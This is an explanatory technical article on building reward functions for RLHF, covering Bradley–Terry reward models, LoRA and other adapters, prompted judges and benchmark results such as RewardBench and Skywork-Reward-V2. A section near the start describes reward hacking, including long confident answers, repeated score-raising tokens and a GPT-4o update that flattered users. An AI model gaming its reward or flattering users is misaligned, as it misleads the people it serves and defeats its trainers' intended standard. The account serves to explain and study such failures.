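# Building the reward function for RLHF: fully trained reward models, small adapters and prompted judges

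## What a reward function does in RLHF, and the two choices in building one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is justified. People compare answers, and developers either train a scoring function, called the reward function, on those comparisons or give it a written description of people's preferences. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that score well while staying close to the model it started as.

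### The training loop

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook (Lambert, 2025), describes it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions, using roughly 10,000 example answers, most written by people. They then collect comparisons between answers and train a copy of the model to predict them. This copy becomes the reward function. In the last step, the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward function scores each answer, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward function and 31,000 for the final step.

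For each comparison, a labeller usually sees a prompt with two answers and picks one, sometimes also marking how strong the preference is (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*). Some projects have labellers rank four or more answers at once. Either way, the data ends up as a list of trios, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

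In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward. For example, the rules of chess determine whether a chess program wins or loses. In RLHF, the developer builds the reward function, which gives them a lot of freedom but also room for mistakes. RLHF is simpler in one respect, because a whole answer counts as one action and usually gets one score.

RLHF is now only part of how developers train a model after pretraining. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so developers don't need a model of human preference. They still need a reward function built on preferences for tasks where no checker exists. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 at large scale on checkable reasoning problems, then used both such problems and reward models for general preferences in the last stage. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train a separate specialist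 for each domain and then merge the specialists into one model.

### The objective, and what the optimiser does with the score

Training aims at a high average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

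Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, and $y$ is an answer. The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ gives its probabilities for all possible answers to $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over prompts and then over the answers the policy generates. The reward function $r$ assigns the number $r(x,y)$ to answer $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to increase its reward. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations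 use a penalty of this kind as of 2026.

This objective has an exact solution, which shows how strongly $r$ affects the policy. The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets $\beta$ to 0.05 in its main training runs. At that setting, if the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring answer $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as often. Real runs stop short of the optimum, but they push the policy toward it, and the push is just as strong when the 0.1 difference is an error.

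Optimisers differ in how they use the score:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each answer's score with a learned forecast of the score to expect, and moves the policy in small, limited steps towards answers that beat the forecast.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average score in place of the forecast.
- Best-of-N sampling changes no weights at all; it draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

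Best-of-N depends only on which answer scores highest, while PPO and GRPO also depend on the gaps between scores. If every answer in a GRPO group gets the same score, none is above or below average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to work around this problem in their own training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another popular method, trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers, so it needs no separate reward function.

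### Reward hacking

Suppose a call centre pays its staff for every call they close. Some will start hanging up on difficult callers. The number of closed calls goes up and the service gets worse, because the manager was using closed calls as a stand-in for good service and staff found a way to close more calls without providing it.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy's score rises without the policy becoming better by the standard that the score stands for. It is also called over-optimisation, a term that *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) uses for the point at which further optimisation against a learned reward model starts to hurt the true objective. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward gets higher scores on new prompts too, but the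 score is an imperfect measure of the intended standard.

Lambert's examples of typical results are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens repeated because they happen to raise the score. A much more public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated nearly anything users said. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Lecture 9* of the textbook's companion course, Lambert notes that the training run had looked healthy on the company's own metrics. The KL penalty limits such failures by lowering the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from the reference model's, but it applies to good and bad changes alike.

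### Which weights to train, and what form the output takes

Anyone building a reward function starts from a pretrained language model, called the backbone, and must make two separate decisions. The usual terms tend not to distinguish them clearly.

One choice is how many of the backbone's weights to train on preference data. Training all of them gives a full reward model. The developer can also freeze the backbone and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds pairs of small matrices to the existing ones. Or the developer can train nothing and use the model as a prompted judge, with a prompt that explains how to judge.

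The other choice is whether the model outputs a number or text. A scalar head is a final layer that produces a single number in place of text. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the chosen answer's number above the rejected one's. A generative reward model instead writes its judgment as text, often with reasons, and ends with a grade or a choice such as "A".

PPO and GRPO need a numeric reward, so the developer has to turn a judge's written verdict into a number. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one answer at a time, and software reads the grade from the text. In pairwise scoring, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the developer has to convert these choices into scores, for instance by counting wins. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that use the probability the model gives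 to the verdict word as the score. Plain grades can produce ties, which give GRPO no signal. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate answers from 1 to 10, the models often gave several answers to one prompt the same rating.

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" blurs the difference between prompting a model to write judgments and training it to do so. Lambert gives it as another name for generative reward modelling, and explains the core idea as prompting an existing model with instructions. But some judges that write text were trained for the task. Prometheus, a judge from 2024, is a Llama 2 model that its developers fine-tuned to write feedback followed by a grade. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter judge that learned from about 20,000 examples in a first phase and 20,000 preference pairs in a second.

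Adapters work with either kind of output. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which answers to label, uses LoRA to train reward models on an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Li and colleagues also used LoRA on a frozen backbone, but their judge writes a critique comparing two answers and then names the better one. They trained it on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had critiques written by human annotators.

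| Weights trained | Number from a scalar head | Written judgment |
|---|---|---|
| All | InstructGPT's reward model | Prometheus |
| A few (adapter) | The LoRA reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* | The EnGRICH judge of Li and colleagues |
| None | No example: a new head is random until someone trains it | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge by Malik and colleagues |

Gemini is the only prompted judge among the three generative entries in the right-hand column. The middle row has one adapter with a scalar head and one that produces text. One cell is empty because a scalar head is itself a set of new weights, so training even the head alone would put the design in the row above.

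Papers that report LoRA results don't always make clear whether the adapter is attached to the policy or to the reward model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests language-model judges as the source of the training reward, but it compares LoRA with full training for the policy that learns from those judges. Such a comparison is not evidence about whether an adapter makes a good reward function.

Keeping the two decisions separate helps explain why one reward function outperforms another. If a trained judge that writes critiques beats a prompted judge that also writes them, the training is probably the reason. If the trained judge beats a full reward model with a scalar head, the cause could be the written output, the backbone or the data.

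### Grounds of comparison, and two benchmarks

The designs differ in four ways. Accuracy is how often the reward function prefers the better answer. Cost includes both training and running the reward function, which may have to score a very large number of answers. Interpretability is how much a person can find out about why an answer got its score. Ease of change is how little work it takes to alter the reward function when the desired behaviour changes.

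Accuracy is the most often reported measure of a reward function, and many of the published results come from two benchmarks. Both measure static accuracy, which is how well the reward function ranks a fixed set of answers. No policy trains on the reward function in these tests, so a good result does not guarantee a good training run.

Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench in 2024. They objected that labellers had disagreed so often in the older test sets, which came from the preference data of earlier RLHF projects, that accuracy could not get much past 60 to 70%. RewardBench instead uses pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as working code against the same code with a bug. The reward function scores the chosen and rejected answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The 2,985 items cover chat, harder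 chat questions with misleading answers, safety, and reasoning. The original overall score also included several of the older test sets, at half weight.

RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, is harder. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the first benchmark. A figure from one therefore cannot stand beside a figure from the other. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. There are six domains:

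| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as the domain's guidelines require |
| Focus | 495 | It responds to the actual question, not a slightly altered one |
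| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several equally correct answers |

Ties works differently from the rest. A typical prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. A reward function should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. Part of the Ties score therefore depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A policy trained on a reward function that scores "red" much higher than "green" would learn to say "red", even though both answers are correct.

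The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Ties has about a fifth as many prompts as Focus, so each Ties prompt affects the overall score nearly five times as much as each Focus prompt.

Malik and colleagues ran each prompted judge in two ways, picking the best of four answers and rating each answer from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. A judge that gives the right answer and one wrong answer the same top rating earns half a point. Reporting the better of two results favours prompted judges a little, but their scores also depend heavily on the set-up. The researchers also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help build the Factuality domain. They asked it which of the four answers was most accurate and dropped the items where it disagreed with GPT-4o. It had therefore already picked the right answer to every remaining item once, but when they later tested it as a judge,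 it scored 73.3% on that domain.

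## Reward models with all weights trained

Training every weight of a language model to predict people's choices is the standard way to build a reward function, and it still works well. A model trained this way with only 8 billion parameters had the top score in the RewardBench 2 ranking that Malik and colleagues published.

### The scalar head and the Bradley–Terry loss

At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, the developer replaces this layer with a scalar head, which computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. In the usual set-up, which Lambert describes, the prompt and the answer go in together, and the head uses the hidden state at the last token, the only position where the model has processed the whole answer. For Llama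 3.1 8B, the head has about 4,000 weights and the rest of the model, called the backbone, has 8 billion, so nearly all of the computation behind the score happens in the backbone.

The model scores the chosen and the rejected answer separately. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, then converts the two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen answer:

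$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\right)}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for the pair is $-\log P$, and training lowers its average over the dataset.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.3 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the model gives a 69% chance to the choice the labeller made. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the chance would have been 31% and the loss 1.17.

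Each training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Once the right answer leads by 5 points, the gradient is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

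InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. The developers instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine answers counted no more than a prompt with four.

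### Why scores from different prompts do not compare

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 0.8, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward model could give every answer about cooking an extra 50 points and fit the training data just as well. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better.

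Adding an arbitrary constant to all of a prompt's scores does little harm inside the RLHF loop, where the competing answers share a prompt. Best-of-N picks the same answer whatever the constant is, and GRPO subtracts it along with the group average. PPO's value function has to learn it. The constant causes problems when someone applies a fixed cut-off, for example by keeping only training examples that score above 2. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) advise against using Bradley–Terry scores that way in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their best model's scores on the RewardBench answers ranged from −33.50 to 2.654.

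The size of the gaps carries information, since doubling both scores in the example would raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.83. But reward models' score ranges differ widely, and Malik and colleagues converted scores to ranks before comparing models' preferences. In training, the ideal policy depends on $r/\beta$, so doubling the gaps has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient $\beta$. A developer who switches reward models may therefore have to tune $\beta$ again.

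One possible remedy is to collect comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this using an existing reward model in place of human judges. Cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons did, and they helped most when the answers to each prompt were very similar. It is less clear whether people could make these comparisons, since they may have no clear preference between, for example, a sonnet and an explanation of income tax.

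### Backbone, data and training time

Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley–Terry reward models to find out which choices matter. They used two sets of preference data. The Tulu set has 270,000 pairs, and GPT-4o judged which answer in each was better. The Skywork set has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The backbones included Llama, Qwen and Tulu 3, an open family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2 for the best run of each combination, so differences of a point or so mean little.

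| Backbone | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

Larger backbones did better within a family, but the 8B Llama Instruct model slightly beat the 70B Tulu one on the same data. A backbone's training before reward training seems to matter about as much as a ninefold difference in size. The raw pretrained Llama 8B scored 64.9 with both datasets, eight points below its Instruct version, and the gap for Qwen was five points. Backbones' strengths also carried over to their reward models. Qwen's instruct models are good at mathematics, and the 7B Qwen reward model scored 71.6 on the Math domain, ahead of both 70B models.

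Reward models also favor answers from their backbone's model family. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tulu. The effect was slight, but it could give a policy from the same family higher rewards for answers that are no better.

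The two datasets had different strengths. With Llama 8B Instruct, the Tulu data gave a higher score on Factuality (75.4 against 62.5), and the Skywork data gave a higher score on Focus (92.3 against 76.2). Training on both raised the average for every backbone that the researchers had also trained on one set alone. Qwen's average rose to 73.3, but about 60% of its gain over the Skywork-only version came from Ties, the smallest domain.

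Developers usually train on the preference data for only one epoch, or pass, to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues tried one, two and three epochs in five configurations. In four of them, two epochs scored 0.3 to 3.5 points higher than one, and three never scored higher than two. In the fifth, which had the highest learning rate, each extra epoch made the model worse.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: 40 million pairs

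Malik and colleagues worked with at most 350,000 pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of these pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models, and the original labels varied widely in quality. The team kept 26 million pairs and trained on them with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

People and language models shared the labelling. Language models first wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user would want, and a guideline for judging. Human annotators then checked a small part of the data, using these notes, search engines and AI assistants, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Next came eight rounds of the following loop:

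1. Train a reward model on the pairs that language models have labelled, and test it on the pairs that people have labelled.
2. Find the pairs it gets wrong or is unsure about, and pull similar ones from the unlabelled pool.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

This stage covered about a million pairs. The remaining tens of millions went through an automatic filter. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-verified pairs, then used it, the best model from the loop and the language-model judges to decide which original labels to trust.

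Fewer than 20 human annotators together labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, well under 1% of the final data.

The team trained eight reward models. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench.

| Reward model | Average |
|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 |
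| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B (best earlier open model) | 73.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 |
| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with relabelled discards added | 88.6 |

The team also trained the last model on discarded pairs after reversing their labels. The gains extended to policy training. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the V2 Llama 8B reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 31.6 for one trained with the earlier Skywork model of the same size.

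The 1.7B model beat the 70B one on five of the seven benchmarks but lost on both versions of RewardBench, by 8.2 points on the second. The two models also learned from different data, and nobody trained a 70B backbone on the curated pairs. The result shows that good data can make up for a large difference in size. Size still seems to matter, since the Qwen3 models gain 8.4 points between 0.6B and 8B when trained on the same data. The choice of backbone matters almost as much, with Llama beating Qwen3 by 6.5 points at 8B.

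The best evidence that the new dataset helps comes from comparing two Skywork models with the same backbone, Llama 3.1 8B. The model trained on the new dataset scores 16.7 points higher than the earlier one. Quantity alone doesn't explain the gain, because the model did not improve when Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their starting set, whereas 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform the earlier 70B model.

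Human judgment also seems hard to leave out. After eight rounds, models trained on unfiltered data averaged 72.2. Filtering by language models and a reward model without human labels raised this to 74.2, and filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0. But the humans had to label carefully. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators with the notes, search and AI tools improved it by 3.2.

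Some of V2's strength probably comes from the language models that helped label its data. Liu and colleagues had those models vote on the benchmark questions, and their combined votes averaged 86.0, almost the same as the Llama 8B reward model trained partly on their labels. The vote did better than the reward model on questions with a checkable answer and worse on most of the others.

### Ratings in place of comparisons

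Bradley–Terry training uses comparisons between answers. The main alternative is regression, which trains the scalar head to reproduce a rating that people gave to a single answer. Until late 2024 nobody could compare the two methods fairly, because each public dataset had only one kind of label. Wang and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, collected both kinds for the same answers. Annotators rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then picked the better of two answers and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The team used about 6,800 pairs for training and started every model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

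On the first RewardBench, regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and ordinary Bradley–Terry scored 91.5. The ordinary loss ignores how strong a preference is, so the researchers tried two ways of including it. Suppose the annotators called the chosen answer in the earlier pair, which had a gap of 0.8, "much better", which counts as 3. A margin loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, subtracts 3 from the gap before computing the loss. This raises the loss from 0.37 to 2.31, and the model now needs a gap well above 3 to bring it down. A scaled loss instead multiplies the original 0.37 by 3. The margin brought no improvement, while scaling raised the score to 92.7, about level with regression. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

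The best result came from using both kinds of label. A model that learned from the ratings first and the comparisons second scored 93.7, and 94.1 after the researchers extrapolated its weights in the direction the second stage had moved them. That was the top score on the leaderboard in October 2024. Because the data matched so closely, the test suggests that the choice between the two losses matters little for accuracy, as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. One practical advantage of regression is that its scores stay on the annotators' scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a fixed cut-off makes sense.

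Wang and colleagues also trained the same backbone to write out the annotators' reasons and then name the winner. The resulting model scored 88.1, below every model with a scalar head. With so few examples, this result is weak evidence about written judgments in general.

Other changes to the loss have had mixed results. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models. But when Liu and colleagues compared several published reward models derived from one 27B Gemma model, all the versions with altered losses scored lower on average than the original.

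### One score per answer and one average rater

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has one hidden quality score and that every labeller's choice is a noisy reading of those scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some consequences. The model doesn't allow ties, and it requires that people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Helpfulness, safety and accuracy are combined into one number, which stays the same whichever alternatives the answer is compared with.

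A preference label also leaves out the reason for the choice. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues, the reward model has to infer from many similar examples which quality decided each one, and it can learn a surface feature that correlates with winning instead. RM-Bench tests for this with near-identical answers, one of which contains an error. The earlier 70B model picked the correct answer 80.0% of the time when both had the same style, but only 54.0% of the time, close to chance, when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. The Llama 8B model from Skywork-Reward-V2 fell only from 95.0% to 86.5%, so better data helps a great deal.

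Better data may not help where the raters disagree. Imagine a woman asks what to tell her father, who has dementia and wants to know every morning where his late wife is. One answer advises gently telling him the truth each time, and the other advises not correcting him and getting him to talk about his wife. Suppose 100 experienced dementia nurses compare the answers, and 60 prefer the second.

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is $\log(60/40)$, or 0.41 in favour of the second answer. The gap would be the same if all 100 nurses were nearly indifferent and each picked the second answer six times out of ten. A firm split and a mild shared preference therefore produce the same scores, although a good adviser would treat them very differently.

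Optimisation then magnifies the gap. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.05, the ideal policy gives the second answer about 3,300 times as often as the first. The policy would reproduce the nurses' 60–40 split only if $\beta$ were 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving everyone the majority's advice.

With three answers, the scores can fail to match what most nurses prefer. Suppose a third answer, C, suggests asking the care home's staff to handle the question. A third of the nurses rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each nurse is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

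Developers mostly leave such cases out. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators rate each pair and kept only the three votes closest to one another. They dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement, and also the 22% of samples whose votes averaged about zero, as happens when two annotators mildly prefer one answer and the third mildly prefers the other. After they removed the outlying votes and the contested pairs, their measure of agreement between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any that an annotator could not decide. They acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

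This filtering is justified because, in early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mix of opposing preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. It probably does little harm for most of their data, since they classed about three quarters of the pairs as objective. But users will still ask about dementia, and the reward model will give each answer a single score. That score is based largely on cases where people agreed, and it doesn't show that people disagree about prompts like this one. Reward models that score several qualities separately can show that one answer is kinder and the other more honest, but someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

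## Reward models trained through small adapters

Training a full reward model changes billions of weights. Adapters rely on the possibility that far fewer numbers are enough to describe that change. Developers usually train adapters with the same Bradley–Terry loss as full reward models. In the most direct comparison so far, reward models with adapters ranked answers about as well as full ones, or a point or two worse.

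### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes a matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 16, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. $A$ reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and $B$ turns those 16 into 4,096 outputs. The product $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W$, but its output depends on only 16 independent patterns in the input, so the rank limits how complicated the change can be.

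The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), rank-256 adapters on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B have 0.70 billion weights. The count is proportional to the rank, so rank-16 adapters on the same layers would have about 44 million.

$B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training as an exact copy of the backbone. Most implementations multiply $BA$ by a constant divided by the rank, which lets roughly the same learning rate work at different ranks.

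The developer has to train a new scalar head together with the adapter, unless the starting model is already a reward model, in which case the head can stay frozen. *HARVE* (2026), for instance, includes rank-16 adapters trained on only 628 or 942 pairs with the reward head frozen. A quarter or a sixth of those pairs were examples of reward hacking, and the rest ordinary preference data.

After training, the developer can compute $BA$ once and add it to $W$. The merged model has the same size and speed as a fully trained reward model. The developer can also keep the adapter separate, so that many adapters can share one copy of the backbone. Some servers can process requests for different adapters in the same batch.

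### Other ways to train few weights

LoRA is one of several methods that freeze most of the backbone's weights. The table shows how many weights each method trains for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

| Method | Weights trained in the matrix | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 16,777,216 | Changes every weight |
| Layer freezing | 16,777,216 or none | Trains the upper layers in full and leaves the lower ones alone |
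| DoRA, rank 16 | 135,168 | Trains the length of each column separately and uses LoRA to change its direction |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | Adds $BA$ |
| Head only | None | Trains just the scalar head, which has about 4,000 weights |

Head-only training is the most restrictive option because the head can only reweight features that the backbone already computes. If nothing in the hidden state distinguishes a correct proof from a plausible wrong one, the head cannot separate them. LoRA and DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) can change the features themselves.

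### Google's comparison of LoRA with full training

The most direct comparison of full training and adapters is Google's *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which trained reward models both ways on five tasks. In three tasks, the model chose between two texts, picking the less harmful answer, the more helpful answer or the better summary of a Reddit post. In the fourth, it judged whether an action on an Android phone was correct, and the fifth involved questions about images. The researchers used three sizes of PaLM 2 (XXS, XS and S) for the first four tasks and Gemini Pro for the images. They attached adapters only to the attention matrices, which meant training less than 0.1% of the large model's weights.

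The table gives accuracy for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three. The last two columns compare LoRA with full training.

| Task | Full | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Peak memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76.6 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.0 | 43% | 1.6× |
| Helpfulness | 83.2 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 48% | 1.5× |
| Reddit summaries | 78.7 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 50% | 1.7× |
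| Phone actions | 93.1 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 56% | 1.9× |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches full training. Their headline figures for the three text tasks are the rank-4 results, which were the best or second best of the four ranks. Full training beat 13 of the 16 adapters in the table, and its average lead across all 16 was 0.9 points. This may overstate how consistent the gap is, because the four adapters in each row are compared with the same full training run, and a lucky run would make all four look worse.

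The adapter's rank made no clear difference. Ranks 1 and 16 scored 1.7 and 1.5 points below full training on average, while rank 4 matched it. If the adapters had been too small for the task, rank 16 should have done best.

The paper also reports that LoRA falls slightly short on the smallest backbone and catches up as the backbone grows, but the evidence for this trend is weak. On PaLM 2 XXS, the adapters were 0.9 to 2.4 points behind full training on the text tasks but 1.4 to 2.7 points ahead on phone actions. On the larger PaLM 2 S, they still trailed by 1.0 to 2.3 points on helpfulness. The image results are hard to use because one table has every adapter 0.6 to 1.2 points behind full training, while another lists a gain of 0.5 for LoRA.

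The savings are clearer. LoRA used 43% to 74% as much peak memory as full training and ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast, with the smallest gains on the image task. The adapter's rank hardly affected either figure. Memory use falls because the optimiser stores extra values only for the weights it trains. Speed improves less because every step still runs the whole backbone. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full training's, which would make it 1.5 times as fast.

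All these accuracy figures come from test examples in the same datasets as the training examples. Sidahmed and colleagues warn that LoRA models may overfit or be open to reward hacking, but they did not test for either. When they compared policies, they trained every policy for a given task with the same fixed reward model, so the study does not show whether a LoRA reward model trains as good a policy as a fully trained one.

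### Newer evidence from small models and small datasets

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) tried adapters on much smaller backbones. The TinyRM models have 150 or 400 million parameters and build on ModernBERT, an encoder that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. Each prompt contains an instruction, two answers and a sentence with a blank for the number of the better answer. Pan tried different combinations of DoRA adapters and layer freezing, and trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety.

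| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One 400M model for all domains | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| 70B reward model (Llama3-SteerLM-RM) | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 400M reasoning specialist slightly outscored a reward model 175 times its size on the first RewardBench. The comparison favored it because TinyRM takes both answers as input at once, which the official test does not allow, and because each specialist handles only one kind of question. The single model trained for all three domains scored almost 11 points lower overall, and Pan could not merge the specialists into a good general model by averaging their weights.

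In TinyRM, Pan reports that DoRA clearly beat full training on reasoning, but gives no figures for the comparison and leaves testing each technique separately to later work. Only the reasoning results in the table are marked as using DoRA, so its advantage may not extend to chat and safety.

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a more controlled comparison of adapters with head-only training. The paper mainly tests a way to generate training data, and it trains reward models on 300 synthetic pairs. The results are again from the first RewardBench.

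| Weights trained | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.7 | 69.6 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| LoRA | 94.4 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 76.2 |

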